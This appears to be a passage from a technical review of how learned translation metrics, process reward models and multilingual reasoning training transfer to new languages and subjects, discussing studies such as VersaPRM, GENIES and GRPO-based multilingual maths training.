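Some learned metrics did very badly on two of the Indian languages, Dogri and Kashmiri, which the averages don't show. For translations from Hindi into Dogri, BLEU reached 0.54 and public COMET 0.50, but xCOMET-XL, a larger related model, scored only 0.10, and CometKiwi, which works without a reference translation, scored 0.02. On Kashmiri, xCOMET-XL scored 0.06 and BLEU 0.36. Ahsan and colleagues note that both languages have almost no digital presence, and neither is among the hundred or so languages in XLM-RoBERTa's training text. Fine-tuning on local labels raised CometKiwi's score on Dogri from 0.02 to 0.61.

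Esperanto is a useful contrast because the base models were trained on plenty of it. *Open Machine Translation for Esperanto* (de Gibert and de Gibert, 2026) tested COMET and MetricX, a fine-tuned metric from Google. Neither had any Esperanto in its fine-tuning data, but their base models were trained on both Esperanto and Spanish. For 100 sentences in each direction between Spanish and Esperanto, an annotator picked the best and the worst of three translations. The researchers counted how often each metric gave the better translation of a pair the better score.

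| Metric | Spanish to Esperanto (% correct) | Esperanto to Spanish (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 52.2 | 66.8 |
| chrF++ | 55.8 | 67.2 |
| COMET | 59.5 | 71.1 |
| MetricX | 66.3 | 70.8 |

Both learned metrics did better than both string formulas in both directions, but the sample is small. After ties are removed, each column covers 294 pairs from 98 sentences, so COMET's lead over chrF++ is only about 11 pairs in either direction. MetricX's lead into Esperanto, about 31 pairs, is more convincing. Each direction had only one annotator. Esperanto may also be an easy case, since most of its vocabulary comes from Romance languages, as de Gibert and de Gibert point out. Nobody has fine-tuned these metrics on Esperanto judgements, so the experiment can't show how much better a metric tuned that way would be.

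Even so, the Dogri and Esperanto results are consistent with each other. A learned metric seems to work in a language without human scores as long as its base model was pretrained on enough text in that language. Biomedical English and German were hardly new to XLM-RoBERTa, which is another reason to suspect that COMET's trouble with biomedical text comes from the human judgements it was trained on.

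### Metrics without fine-tuning

A developer could avoid WMT's judgements by asking a general language model to grade the translation. GEMBA did this with an OpenAI model from 2022, and in the biomedical study it fell from 0.280 to 0.159, a bigger drop than for either version of COMET in the table. This counts against the view that fine-tuning on WMT data causes the weakness, but Zouhar and colleagues could not settle the question because OpenAI had not published the model's training data, which might have included WMT data.

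Newer models do better. *Revisiting Metric Reliability for Fine-grained Evaluation of Machine Translation and Summarization* (Kulkarni, Yari and colleagues, 2025) compared 29 metrics with human ratings in six Indian languages. Prompted language models agreed most closely with the human ratings, and DeepSeek-V3 ranked first. *CompactQE* (Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues) found that open models with fewer than 30 billion weights could outperform fine-tuned metrics at ranking whole translation systems.

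Ranking translation systems is easier than judging individual segments of text, because errors in the segment scores partly cancel out over a large test set. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) reports that large language models were strong at ranking systems, but established metrics that use a reference translation still beat them on individual segments. It also reports that handling a wide range of languages remained a major challenge.

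The 2026 competition covered 21 language pairs, and WMT (2026) added challenge sets on particular domains and on languages outside the main competition. Machine Translate's *WMT26* lists the findings paper as "Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators", a title consistent with Guttmann and colleagues' result.

Prompting a model instead of fine-tuning it can still require human scores. In *Pterodactyl*, one of the 2026 entries, Garland and Berger (2026) had GPT-5.4 score each translation without listing its errors or giving reasons. They used no human scores for fine-tuning, but they needed them to choose between prompts and had suitable ones for only two language pairs, English to Chinese and English to German. WMT had also changed its annotation method that year, so the old scores might not match the new ones. They therefore looked for a prompt whose results changed little when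 they moved the cut-off between "error-free" and "faulty".

The two researchers had no judgements for Northern Sámi, a language of northern Scandinavia that neither of them speaks. They took 2,000 segments, treated half as correct, and damaged the other half with random omissions, insertions and punctuation errors. They admit that this is "nowhere near equivalent" to real data. A metric that detects a missing word may still fail to catch a fluent sentence with the wrong meaning, and testing for that would have required someone who reads Northern Sámi.

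## Graders of mathematical reasoning applied to law, biology and philosophy

A process reward model (PRM) scores each step of a worked solution, which helps a developer choose among several solutions that a language model has written to the same question. Most PRMs were trained on mathematics, the subject of nearly all human step labels. *VersaPRM* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether these PRMs also help in subjects like law, biology and philosophy, and found that they helped very little.

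### From step scores to a chosen answer

A PRM receives a question and a solution divided into steps, usually at the blank lines. For each step it returns a number between 0 and 1, an estimate of how likely the step is to be correct. The usual way to turn these numbers into one score for a solution S with k steps is to take the lowest:

$$\text{score}(S) = \min_{i \le k} \text{PRM}(S)_i$$

The idea is that a single wrong step is enough to ruin a derivation. Suppose a model has written three solutions to a multiple-choice question:

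| Solution | Step scores | Lowest score | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9, 0.3, 0.8 | 0.3 | A |
| 2 | 0.8, 0.7, 0.2 | 0.2 | A |
| 3 | 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.8 | B |

Plain majority voting does not use the PRM and picks A by two votes to one. Weighted majority voting adds up the scores of the solutions that reach each answer, which gives 0.5 for A and 0.8 for B, so B wins. If each solution's score were its average step score instead of its minimum, A would win by 1.23 to 0.87.

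Plain voting is a good baseline because a PRM that gave every solution the same score would produce the same result. Any gain over plain voting therefore comes from the PRM scoring good solutions higher than bad ones.

### Why step labels are expensive

The best-known collection of human step labels is PRM800K, released by OpenAI. Annotators marked about 800,000 steps in machine-written solutions to maths problems as good, neutral or bad. The labels are imperfect. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (Pisano and Navigli, 2026) points out that annotators qualified if they agreed with reference labels more than 75 per cent of the time, and Zeng and colleagues cite an estimate that around 80 per cent of the labelling is accurate.

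A program can check thousands of final answers against an answer key, but to label the steps, someone has to read each one in light of those before it. The multi-subject dataset that Zeng and colleagues later built has 487,380 labelled steps from only 5,750 questions. At one minute per step, a person would need about 8,100 hours to label it. That would cost roughly $220,000 to $300,000 at the rates Zouhar and colleagues paid their linguists, and a lawyer or doctor would probably charge more.

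### Small gains outside mathematics

The test questions came from MMLU-Pro, a set of college-level multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects. Zeng and colleagues drew 150 questions per subject and removed duplicates, which left about 130 to 150 in each. A small general model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, wrote 128 solutions to each question, and the main comparison used 16 of them at a time.

The table shows results for Qwen-2.5-Math-PRM, the strongest maths grader overall, which was trained on PRM800K. The last column shows results for VersaPRM, which Zeng and colleagues trained on step labels from all 14 subjects.

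| Subject | Plain voting (% correct) | Gain with the maths PRM (points) | Gain with VersaPRM (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 62.40 | 4.80 | 6.47 |
| Physics | 58.53 | 2.94 | 6.34 |
| Chemistry | 58.67 | 2.00 | 7.46 |
| Law | 35.93 | 0.35 | 7.93 |
| Philosophy | 44.83 | 0.34 | 4.30 |
| Biology | 75.38 | 0.31 | 4.62 |
| History | 49.20 | 0.20 | 1.47 |

These gains amount to very few questions. The 4.80 points in mathematics are about seven questions out of 150, the 2.00 points in chemistry are three, and the gains in law and philosophy are half a question each. Halves are possible because each score is evidently an average over several draws of 16 solutions. A single score near 60 per cent on 150 questions could easily be eight points off. Both voting methods use the same questions and solutions, which removes much of that uncertainty from the gains, but we still can't tell from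 these results whether the maths PRM is better at law than at history.

Larger groups of subjects give firmer evidence. In the four subjects closest to mathematics (chemistry, physics, engineering and computer science), the maths PRM gained 1.55 points, or about nine questions in 600. In the nine subjects further away, it gained 0.40 points, or about five questions in 1,300. None of the study's five maths PRMs gained as much as one point in those nine. The five results aren't independent, since all the graders scored the same solutions, but they make it unlikely that the small gain is due to one badly trained model.

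A small gain may also mean that there was little to gain. VersaPRM provides the comparison that Calderon and colleagues recommend, with a model trained on the new domain. In history, VersaPRM gained only 1.47 points, so the maths PRM's gain of 0.20 is weak evidence that it failed to transfer. In law, VersaPRM gained 7.93 points, nearly all of which the maths PRM missed. In chemistry, VersaPRM gained almost four times as much as the maths PRM, whose gain would look like a success without that comparison.

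The base model seems to matter as well as the labels. Zeng and colleagues also trained a grader on PRM800K starting from Llama, a general model, whereas Qwen-2.5-Math-PRM started from a mathematics model. The Llama version gained less in mathematics (3.00 points) but more in the nine distant subjects (0.86). The difference in the distant subjects is only about six questions, but it fits another of their results. VersaPRM also worked less well when they built it on the Qwen mathematics model, which they attribute to that model's limited general knowledge.

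### Step labels made by a machine

To get step labels in 14 subjects without paying experts, Zeng and colleagues had one language model grade another. They took up to 500 questions per subject from MMLU-Pro, all outside the test set, and had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write 16 solutions to each. The larger Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct was given the question, the correct answer and the solution, and identified the first bad step, if any. A step counted as bad if it was wrong, irrelevant, too hard to verify or did not lead toward a solution. The researchers labelled every step before it as positive and discarded every step after it.

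This produced 84,098 labelled solutions, of which 36,935 had no bad step. VersaPRM is the Llama grader trained on PRM800K and then fine-tuned on this dataset with LoRA.

Zeng and colleagues checked the labels on one solution marked sound and two marked faulty for each of 30 questions. They agreed with 83 per cent of the "sound" labels and 70 per cent of the "faulty" ones, and from this estimated that about 75 per cent of solutions in the dataset are labelled correctly. That is close to the estimate for PRM800K, but it is based on only 90 solutions. They also did the checking themselves, so the figure may be a poor guide to how often a lawyer or doctor would agree with the labels in law and medicine.

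The labels depended heavily on the help given to the labelling model. When the researchers withheld both the correct answer and the definitions of good and bad steps, agreement on the solutions originally marked as sound fell from 83 to 7 per cent. In a sample of 30, the researchers had judged about 25 solutions to be sound, and the model now marked at least 23 of those as faulty. Agreement on the solutions originally marked as faulty fell only from 70 to 62 per cent, as one would expect from a model that marks nearly every solution as faulty. Because the researchers removed both kinds of help together, the experiment doesn't show which mattered more.

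Even so, the labels were good enough to train on. In law, VersaPRM gained 7.9 points over plain voting, or about 11 questions out of 145, while Math-Shepherd, the best maths PRM in that subject, gained 1.3. (The paper's abstract gives the 1.3-point gain to Qwen-2.5-Math-PRM, but the detailed results show 0.35 for that model.)

Part of VersaPRM's advantage could have come from practice on MMLU-Pro's format and on solutions written by the same small Llama model. To test this, Zeng and colleagues trained one grader on just the maths part of their new dataset and another on a random sample of the same size from all subjects. The second did better, even in mathematics, so familiarity with the format can't fully explain the advantage. VersaPRM also slightly improved results on legal questions when DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger reasoning model, wrote the solutions.

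The remedy still needs questions with known answers. MMLU-Pro already had them for law, philosophy and history, but a firm that wants to grade advice on a new statute would have to pay lawyers to write an answer key before the labelling could begin. That costs less than having people label every step, but the machine labels were meant to avoid this kind of expense.

Older methods of making step labels have the same requirement. For Math-Shepherd, a program cut each solution off after a given step and had a model finish it several times. The step's label depended on how often the continuations reached the right answer. As Pisano and Navigli note, this measures how useful a step is for reaching that answer rather than whether the step is true.

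### Whether to score steps at all

A developer with an answer key could skip the step labels and train a grader on whole solutions marked right or wrong. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared graders that score each step with graders that score the whole solution, under the same conditions. Each type had two versions, one that returned only a number and one that wrote out its checking before giving a verdict.

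Among graders that returned only a number, those that scored each step beat those that scored the whole solution in mathematics, where they were trained on PRM800K labels. This advantage disappeared across the 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro, where a machine produced the step labels. The most reliable grader overall wrote out its checking and then judged the whole solution, while the one that wrote out its checking and judged each step did worst.

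VersaPRM's gains show that training on many subjects helps, but its 487,380 step labels may have added little to what the answer key already contained. A possible reason is that the labelling model had the correct answer and instructions to mark as bad any step that contradicted it. Every solution with a wrong final answer should therefore have had at least one step marked bad.

Lee and colleagues give several reasons why step scoring is weak outside mathematics. One is that long solutions give a step grader more chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly rejects 3 per cent of sound steps, independently of one another, a flawless five-step solution passes 86 per cent of the time and a flawless 30-step solution only 40 per cent. The researchers prove more generally that, under certain assumptions about how the errors vary and correlate, the expected squared error of a step grader's log score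 grows at least in proportion to the number of steps, while that of a whole-solution grader stays below a fixed limit.

The data support this better for the written step grader than for the step grader that returned only a number. Across subjects, the written grader's gain over plain voting was smaller where solutions were longer, with a correlation of −0.61 between gain and length. For the number-only grader, the same type as VersaPRM, the correlation was −0.06, or practically zero.

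Step graders usually learn the rule that everything after the first error is wrong, so they tend to reject solutions that correct an earlier mistake and reach the right answer. Such solutions made up 15.3 per cent of ProcessBench, a set of maths solutions in which people have marked the first error. Step graders did especially badly on them, and larger graders did worse than smaller ones, possibly because they had learned the rule more thoroughly.

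The rule that every step after an error is wrong fits some subjects worse than others. *BioPRM* (2026) describes a grader for laboratory protocols whose labels do not automatically mark unchanged later steps as wrong after an early error. A legal argument with two independent grounds can likewise still hold if one of them fails. If a maths PRM has learned to treat everything after an error as wrong, applying it to such a subject involves a concept shift, which training on more text about biology or law would not correct.

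Noisy labels are another problem. Lee and colleagues deliberately corrupted some of PRM800K's step labels and found that the step grader returning only a number was very sensitive to the errors. Machine labels may also be least reliable for intermediate reasoning, the steps that matter in an argument. *PRO-Step* (2026) describes a step grader for systems that search documents before answering. The research team labelled 50 solutions themselves and agreed with the machine labels 84 per cent of the time. A leading language model also checked the labels. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, its agreement was high for steps that stated an answer (0.82), moderate for searches (0.52) and close to chance for intermediate reasoning (0.12). The last figure is rough because reasoning steps were only a tenth of the sample.

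The written whole-solution grader was slower in Lee and colleagues' tests, taking 0.057 seconds per solution compared with 0.0005 seconds for a grader that returns only a number. But it needed less variety in its training data. When the researchers trained each grader on a single subject instead of all 14, the graders that returned only a number lost a lot of their accuracy, while the written ones lost little or occasionally improved. The written graders also transferred better from MMLU-Pro to separate sets of medical and legal exam questions.

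### Finding the bad step without step labels

Sometimes the location of the error matters in itself, for example when a person has to correct the solution. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, trained a step grader that never saw a step label. Their model gives each step t a probability p_t that the solution has gone wrong by that point. It then combines the probabilities into one prediction for the whole solution:

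$$\hat{p} = \sum_t w_t\, p_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{p_t/\alpha}}{\sum_j e^{p_j/\alpha}}$$

Training compares this prediction with a single label that marks the solution as right or wrong. The steps rated most likely to be wrong get the most weight, and a small α concentrates more of the weight on them. Giving every step some weight prevents a shortcut that the model learned when Jia and colleagues used only the highest probability. Because the model has read the whole solution by the final step, it could assign a high probability of error there and almost none to the earlier steps.

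They tested the method on Zeng and colleagues' multi-subject dataset. Their F1 score is the harmonic mean of the share of faulty solutions in which the grader finds the first error and the share of sound solutions that it accepts, so it is low if either share is low. The grader trained without step labels scored 46.01, and an otherwise identical one trained with them scored 49.45.

That is a small loss for giving up all the step labels, but the experiment's conditions were more favourable than a real project's would be. Jia and colleagues labelled each whole solution by checking whether the machine labeller had marked any step as bad. Someone with only an answer key would have noisier labels, because a solution can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. They also split the dataset at random by solution, so different solutions to the same question could appear in both training and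 test data. Both graders rejected most of the solutions marked as sound. The one trained with step labels accepted 36 per cent of them and the other 33 per cent. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that in mathematics their method still trails graders trained on human step labels.

### Labels from logic and planning puzzles

Another way to avoid the expense is to generate problems in which a program can check every step. Chi and Wang (2026), in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, started from chains of logical deductions that a theorem prover had confirmed. They inserted an error at a chosen step, recalculated everything after it, and turned the result into ordinary English. Nobody has to label these solutions because the position of the first error is already known.

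Training on this material raised a Llama grader's average accuracy at choosing among eight solutions to logic problems from 52.8 to 59.1 per cent. On ProcessBench, which tests mathematical reasoning, its F1 rose from 4.1 without the training to 10.0 with 5,000 examples and 19.2 with 20,000. The steady rise is encouraging, but the transfer to mathematics was still weak. Jia and colleagues' grader, which was trained on mathematics, averaged 40.2 on the same test with a different base model.

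Pisano and Navigli generated training data from planning puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi. A planning program calculates the best move from each position, and their rules give any proposed move one of five scores, from 0 for an illegal move to 1 for an optimal one. Adding about a million of these scored steps to PRM800K and Math-Shepherd improved graders in mathematics and especially in other subjects. Planning puzzles have little in common with philosophy, so the result suggests that some of what a step grader learns doesn't depend much on the subject. It may learn to check whether the previous steps allow the next one, for example, though the result doesn't show that puzzles can replace knowledge of the law.

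General models may also reduce the need for specialised graders. Chi and Wang asked several general models to find the first error in each of 100 of their synthetic solutions. GPT-4o found it in 16 per cent, GPT-5 in 57.5 per cent and Gemini 3.1 in 82.5 per cent. But these were logic problems with clear rules, and the models might do worse where even experts disagree about a step.

### Judging where people can't

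Some questions have no answer key, and nobody could reliably write one. A developer could then only train a grader on questions that people can judge and hope that it works on the others. Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, studied this problem using 69 distribution shifts with known answers as stand-ins for cases where the answers are unknown. Their graders were reward models that picked the better of two responses to an instruction, so guessing would score 50 per cent.

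Some of the results look much better than those for maths PRMs. A LLaMA model with 30 billion parameters, fine-tuned to judge answers to Python programming problems, picked the better of two responses to questions about American history 84 per cent of the time. But this task was easier than ranking solutions to a law exam, because the worse response was usually one that ChatGPT had written to be wrong.

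The fine-tuned graders may also have been favouring responses to which the untuned base model assigns a higher probability. The more probable response is often right, since correct answers tend to resemble ordinary text. Across all the shifts, the fine-tuned grader's choices matched the more probable response 70 per cent of the time and the correct answer only 66 per cent of the time. When the researchers wrote cases in which the natural-sounding response was wrong, the graders often failed. For example, they chose responses that disobeyed an instruction if the text included an offer of $100 for disobeying it.

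Clymer and colleagues collected 15 of the hardest shifts into a benchmark. LoRA fine-tuning had the highest in-domain accuracy of the methods they tried, at 94 per cent. Mass Mean Shift, which finds a direction in the model's internal activity that separates good responses from bad, reached only 86 per cent in-domain but generalised better to the new material. It still scored near or below chance on six of the 15 shifts.

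## Reasoning trained in one language and tested in ten

A maths problem has the same answer in every language, so a model that learns to solve word problems in English should also solve them in German, if it can read German. To test how far this holds, Huang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond English-Centric Training*, trained a small model on school mathematics in one language and tested it in ten. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning both raised the average score, but reinforcement learning raised it more than twice as much.

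### One set of problems, two kinds of training

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Base, a model with three billion weights, on about 8,000 problems from GSM8K, a collection of English word problems with written solutions. One language model translated the problems and solutions, and another checked the translations. The researchers tested the model on MGSM, which consists of 250 other GSM8K problems that people had translated.

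For SFT, the researchers used the written solutions. For RL, they used a method called GRPO, in which the model writes several solutions to each problem and a program checks the final answers. Solution i, with reward R_i, then receives an "advantage":

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

Training makes solutions with a positive advantage more probable and the others less probable. Suppose a right solution earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, and two of eight solutions are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right solution gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from that problem.

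| Test language | Before training | SFT in English | RL in English | RL in German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 63.4 | 64.7 | 85.8 | 91.0 |
| Spanish | 57.7 | 56.4 | 77.3 | 82.7 |
| Chinese | 48.3 | 54.5 | 72.1 | 77.6 |
| French | 38.9 | 56.2 | 76.6 | 80.0 |
| German | 33.5 | 50.7 | 70.8 | 80.5 |
| Russian | 30.3 | 55.5 | 64.9 | 81.3 |
| Japanese | 19.5 | 36.9 | 61.2 | 67.8 |
| Thai | 17.6 | 44.1 | 61.0 | 75.3 |
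| Swahili | 7.3 | 6.9 | 9.5 | 15.9 |
| Bengali | 1.2 | 26.2 | 47.5 | 63.3 |
| Average | 31.8 | 45.2 | 62.7 | 71.5 |

Swahili scores barely changed after training in English. The model solved one fewer of the 250 problems after SFT and five or six more after RL. The base model's Swahili was probably too weak for better arithmetic to help, much as translation metrics failed on Dogri. A larger seven-billion-parameter version reached 68.3 in Bengali after English RL but only 19.2 in Swahili.

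More Swahili training data helps. *Rethinking the Multilingual Reasoning Gap with Layer Swap* (2026) describes an eight-billion-parameter model fine-tuned separately on translated text in each of six languages. The Swahili version trailed the French, German, Spanish and Chinese ones by roughly 18 points with about 100 million tokens per language, and by 7 points with about 10 billion.

### How much of the gain crosses languages

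Huang and colleagues summarise each model with a generalisation score, which measures how much of the possible improvement it achieved:

$$\text{Gen} = \frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{l \in L}\frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{tuned}}(l) - \text{Acc}_{\text{base}}(l)}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{base}}(l)}$$

Here L is the set of test languages and Acc is accuracy as a fraction. In German, the base model's accuracy was 33.5 per cent, leaving a possible gain of 66.5 points. English RL raised accuracy by 37.3 points, or 56 per cent of the possible gain, and English SFT raised it by 17.2 points, or 26 per cent. Averaged over all ten languages, this share is 18.1 per cent for English SFT. The paper reports 49.1 per cent for English RL, but the accuracies in its table give 47.5.

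The average includes the training language, so Gen rises with any improvement, whether or not it transfers to another language. *How Well Does Mathematical Reasoning Transfer Across Languages in English-Centric LLMs?* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) instead divides the relative gain in a new language by the relative gain in the training language. Applied to Huang and colleagues' German results, this measure reverses the ranking of RL and SFT. English RL raised the German score by 111 per cent of its starting value and the English score by 35 per cent, a ratio of 3.2. English SFT raised them by 51 and 2 per cent, a ratio of 25. SFT scores higher only because it barely improved the model's English results. Yang and colleagues use their measure only as a supplement to raw accuracy, which seems wise.

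A better check is to compare with local training, as Calderon and colleagues recommend. This is possible because Huang and colleagues trained separate models in English and six other languages. The base model averaged 38.0 on those six languages.

| Method | Trained in English | Trained in the test language | Share of the local gain that English training achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 51.7 | 57.6 | 70% |
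| RL | 70.5 | 78.8 | 80% |

So RL transferred only slightly better than SFT. Most of its lead came from larger gains in every language, including English, where SFT added only 1.3 points.

### Learning mathematics or learning to answer

A base model has had no training in following instructions. It may work out the right number but fail to put it in the box that the marking program checks, or keep writing until the answer is hard to find. Training in any language could fix this, raising the scores without improving the model's mathematics.

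Some of the gains seem to come from abilities the model already had. English SFT raised the Bengali score by 25 points but the English score by only 1.3. If the English solutions had taught the model much new arithmetic, its English score would probably have risen more. Huang and colleagues also tested their models on MMath500, a translated set of harder problems. The base model averaged 30.9 per cent, but it solved 61.2 per cent of the problems at least once in six attempts. The best RL model averaged 61.4 per cent. Training may mostly have made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally.

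Yang and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. They trained two versions of a seven-billion-weight Qwen model by RL on 1,000 English problems and averaged the scores over eleven languages and four tests. The base version rose from 12.0 to 22.5, while the instruction-tuned version rose from 22.5 to 23.5. But format can't be the whole explanation, because Huang and colleagues report the same trends when the prompt includes four worked examples.

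The science results need the same caution, because the test, MGPQA-D, gives four options per question and guessing would score about 25. It consists of very difficult questions in English, Chinese and German. SFT on English mathematics lowered the average score from 20.6 to 9.8, while RL raised it to 26.2. A model that had only forgotten its science would still score about 25, so the SFT model more likely failed to give a usable answer to many of the questions, including those in English, where its score fell from 21.1 to 12.5. RL avoided this damage, but a score of 26.2 is no evidence that the model could reason about science.

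On MMath500, SFT also did better than its average suggests. For this test, the researchers used a different training set of 45,000 problems with more detailed reasoning. English RL averaged 55.7 and English SFT 46.8, but SFT scored higher in German (56.0 to 50.9) and very slightly higher in French and Spanish. Across English and these three languages, SFT averaged 57.3 and RL 56.5. RL's overall lead came from Chinese and Japanese, where SFT scored only 33.6 and 18.1.

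Machine translation probably handicapped SFT more than RL, because SFT trains a model to reproduce every word of a translated solution. After SFT on the German version of the 45,000 problems, the model scored 30.6 on MMath500, slightly lower than before fine-tuning. Three language models judged Huang and colleagues' translations about as good as those in another translated dataset, but the comparison used only 20 examples per language. Translated solutions may still be the best available. *Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages* (Barua, Eisape and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuning on machine-translated English reasoning worked better than fine-tuning on reasoning that a large model had produced in the target language.

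### Switching to English in mid-problem

Huang and colleagues suggest that RL helps partly because it leaves the model free to choose the language it reasons in. Their German-trained RL model almost never answered a German question in German. In one problem, a maths club sells 54 biscuits at three for a dollar, 20 cupcakes at two dollars each and 35 brownies at one dollar each, with costs of 15 dollars. The model worked in English, keeping the German word "Kekse" for biscuits, and correctly calculated a profit of 78 dollars. Another version, also rewarded for staying in the question's language, worked in German and got 76.

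The English-trained RL model, by contrast, answered 96 per cent of German questions in German. This difference may help explain German training's advantage on MMath500. The advantage disappeared on the English questions, where both models reasoned in English and scored 62.8 and 62.7. On MGSM, the German-trained model was also five points better on the English questions, so something else must have contributed there.

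To test the idea, the researchers gave half the reward for a correct answer and half for using the question's language. The average score on MMath500 fell from 61.4 to 52.0 for the German-trained model and from 61.3 to 53.9 for the Chinese-trained model. They concluded that forcing a model to stay in one language impairs its reasoning.

In *What Does Post-Training Change in Multilingual Reasoning?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model to reason in the question's language with little loss of accuracy. They fine-tuned a four-billion-weight Qwen3 model on about 43,000 solutions in six languages, then trained two versions with RL. They rewarded one version only for correct answers. It got 60.5 per cent of non-English competition problems right but reasoned in the question's language only 8.7 per cent of the time. They rewarded the other version for using the question's language as well,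 and it got 60.1 per cent right while reasoning in that language 99.8 per cent of the time.

The design of the reward may explain part of the disagreement. Li and colleagues at first gave the language bonus to wrong answers as well, and between 44 and 82 per cent of all the reward went to wrong answers. They then restricted the bonus to correct answers. Huang and colleagues' reward had the same flaw throughout, so their model could get half the full reward for a wrong arithmetic answer in fluent German. Li and colleagues' model had also practised reasoning in each language beforehand. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) cites another experiment, on small models, in which a language reward restored the right language without lowering accuracy.

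A model's usefulness depends on whether its users can follow its reasoning, as well as on its accuracy. A pupil who reads only German can check the answer 78 against the back of the book but can't follow working written in English.

### Copying better answers

The second proposed cause is that an RL model learns from answers it wrote itself, which suit it better than someone else's. Huang and colleagues tested this with rejection sampling. They took ten answers per problem from the German-trained RL model, kept the correct ones, and used them for ordinary fine-tuning with the same amount of data as in SFT. The resulting model averaged 66.8 on MGSM, compared with 46.3 for SFT on the original solutions and 71.5 for RL.

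Copying better answers closed four-fifths of the gap between SFT and RL, so copying itself can't be the main problem. But the answers came from a model that RL had already improved, and it had probably written many of them in English. The experiment can't separate the effect of self-generated answers from the effects of a better teacher and a change of language. Starting with SFT also seems to have hindered later learning, since German SFT followed by German RL averaged only 52.6.

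The third explanation is that RL changes the model's internal representations less than SFT does. For each RL model, the researchers averaged the vectors in its last layer and measured how far this average had moved from the base model's. The distance was 2.26 after English training, 1.82 after Chinese and 1.75 after German, and the models that moved less scored higher. This is the weakest of the three arguments. The comparison includes no SFT model, so it can't explain why RL beat SFT. The German model trained with the language reward also moved less than the English-trained model, with a distance of 1.91, but it scored lower on MMath500.

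### Why German training beat English

Of the seven training languages, English gave the worst results on MGSM with RL and German the best. With SFT the choice of language hardly mattered, with averages ranging only from 45.2 to 47.6. Huang and colleagues suspect that a model generates more varied solutions in a language where it is less certain, which gives RL more to choose from. For six of the languages, they measured the base model's perplexity, which is 1 if the model is certain of every next token and rises with its uncertainty. Ranking these languages from lowest to highest perplexity gives almost exactly the same order as ranking them from worst to best RL results.

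| Language | Perplexity of the base model's answers | Average on MGSM after RL in that language |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.186 | 62.7 |
| Chinese | 1.248 | 66.0 |
| Spanish | 1.267 | 69.4 |
| French | 1.332 | 70.7 |
| German | 1.414 | 71.5 |
| Japanese | 1.440 | 70.9 |

This fits the advantage formula, in which a problem contributes nothing if all the attempts at it succeed or all fail. The English-trained model may have run out of useful problems sooner. However, six languages is a small sample, and the researchers repeated the tests but not the training, so chance differences between training runs could explain some of the spread.

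Training in a language other than English helped much less when Yang and colleagues used the instruction-tuned model with seven billion weights. RL on Chinese problems gave an average of 55.0, and RL on English problems gave 54.2. Combining languages helped more. Adding Russian versions of the 1,000 English problems raised the average to 57.9, while training on 2,000 different English problems gave 55.8.

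Huang and colleagues also tried a mixture of English, Chinese and German, keeping the total amount of data unchanged. It averaged 68.1, below German alone but well above English alone. *From Unverifiable Domain Text to Cross-Lingual RLVR via Code-Switched Task Synthesis* (2026) mixes languages within a single task. On Korean medical tests and on cybersecurity tests in four languages, this gave better average results in the target languages than training on one language or on a mixture of separate tasks. The method could be useful in practice because it turns English specialist text into questions that a program can mark.

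### Larger and better-trained models

Yang and colleagues also compared SFT and RL directly, using the same 1,000 English problems and the same instruction-tuned model.

| Test languages | Before training | SFT in English | RL in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 74.8 | 76.8 | 79.2 |
| All eleven | 50.9 | 50.8 | 54.2 |
| Bengali, Swahili and Telugu | 27.4 | 22.1 | 29.5 |

RL led again, but by 3.4 points overall, compared with 17.5 in Huang and colleagues' main experiment. Model size is unlikely to explain the difference, because RL led by 18.6 points when Huang and colleagues repeated their experiment on a base model with seven billion weights. The instruction-tuned model could already present an answer, so it probably had less to gain, although the two studies also used different problems and amounts of data.

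The loss in Bengali, Swahili and Telugu is the clearest case here of fine-tuning that helps in one language and hurts performance in others. A developer who tested only in English would have seen a two-point improvement. Yang and colleagues saw a similar pattern among 13 publicly available models with up to 32 billion weights, where RL-trained models usually did better than SFT-trained ones in languages with little training text. This is weaker evidence than the matched comparison because those models differ in many other ways.

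Li and colleagues' results suggest that some of the harm from SFT is unrelated to the change of language between training and testing. Their starting model had already been trained extensively in mathematics. Further SFT on English solutions lowered its accuracy on English problems from 86.2 to 74.5 per cent, and SFT on solutions in any one of five other languages lowered it to between 73.7 and 76.2. Training on the new solutions seems to have overwritten part of what the model had learned, whatever language they were in. Tests in new languages alone therefore can't easily settle the wider dispute over whether SFT makes models memorise.

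### When the answer depends on the language

RL can also transfer between languages on tasks with more linguistic content than arithmetic. *Incentivizing Parametric Knowledge via Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports an experiment on translating culturally specific names. Training on Arabic, Japanese, Korean, Thai and Chinese raised accuracy on German, Spanish, French, Italian and Turkish by 7.3 points, and training on the second group raised accuracy on the first by 6.3 points. Working out what a name refers to is useful in all of these languages, even though the right translation differs in each.

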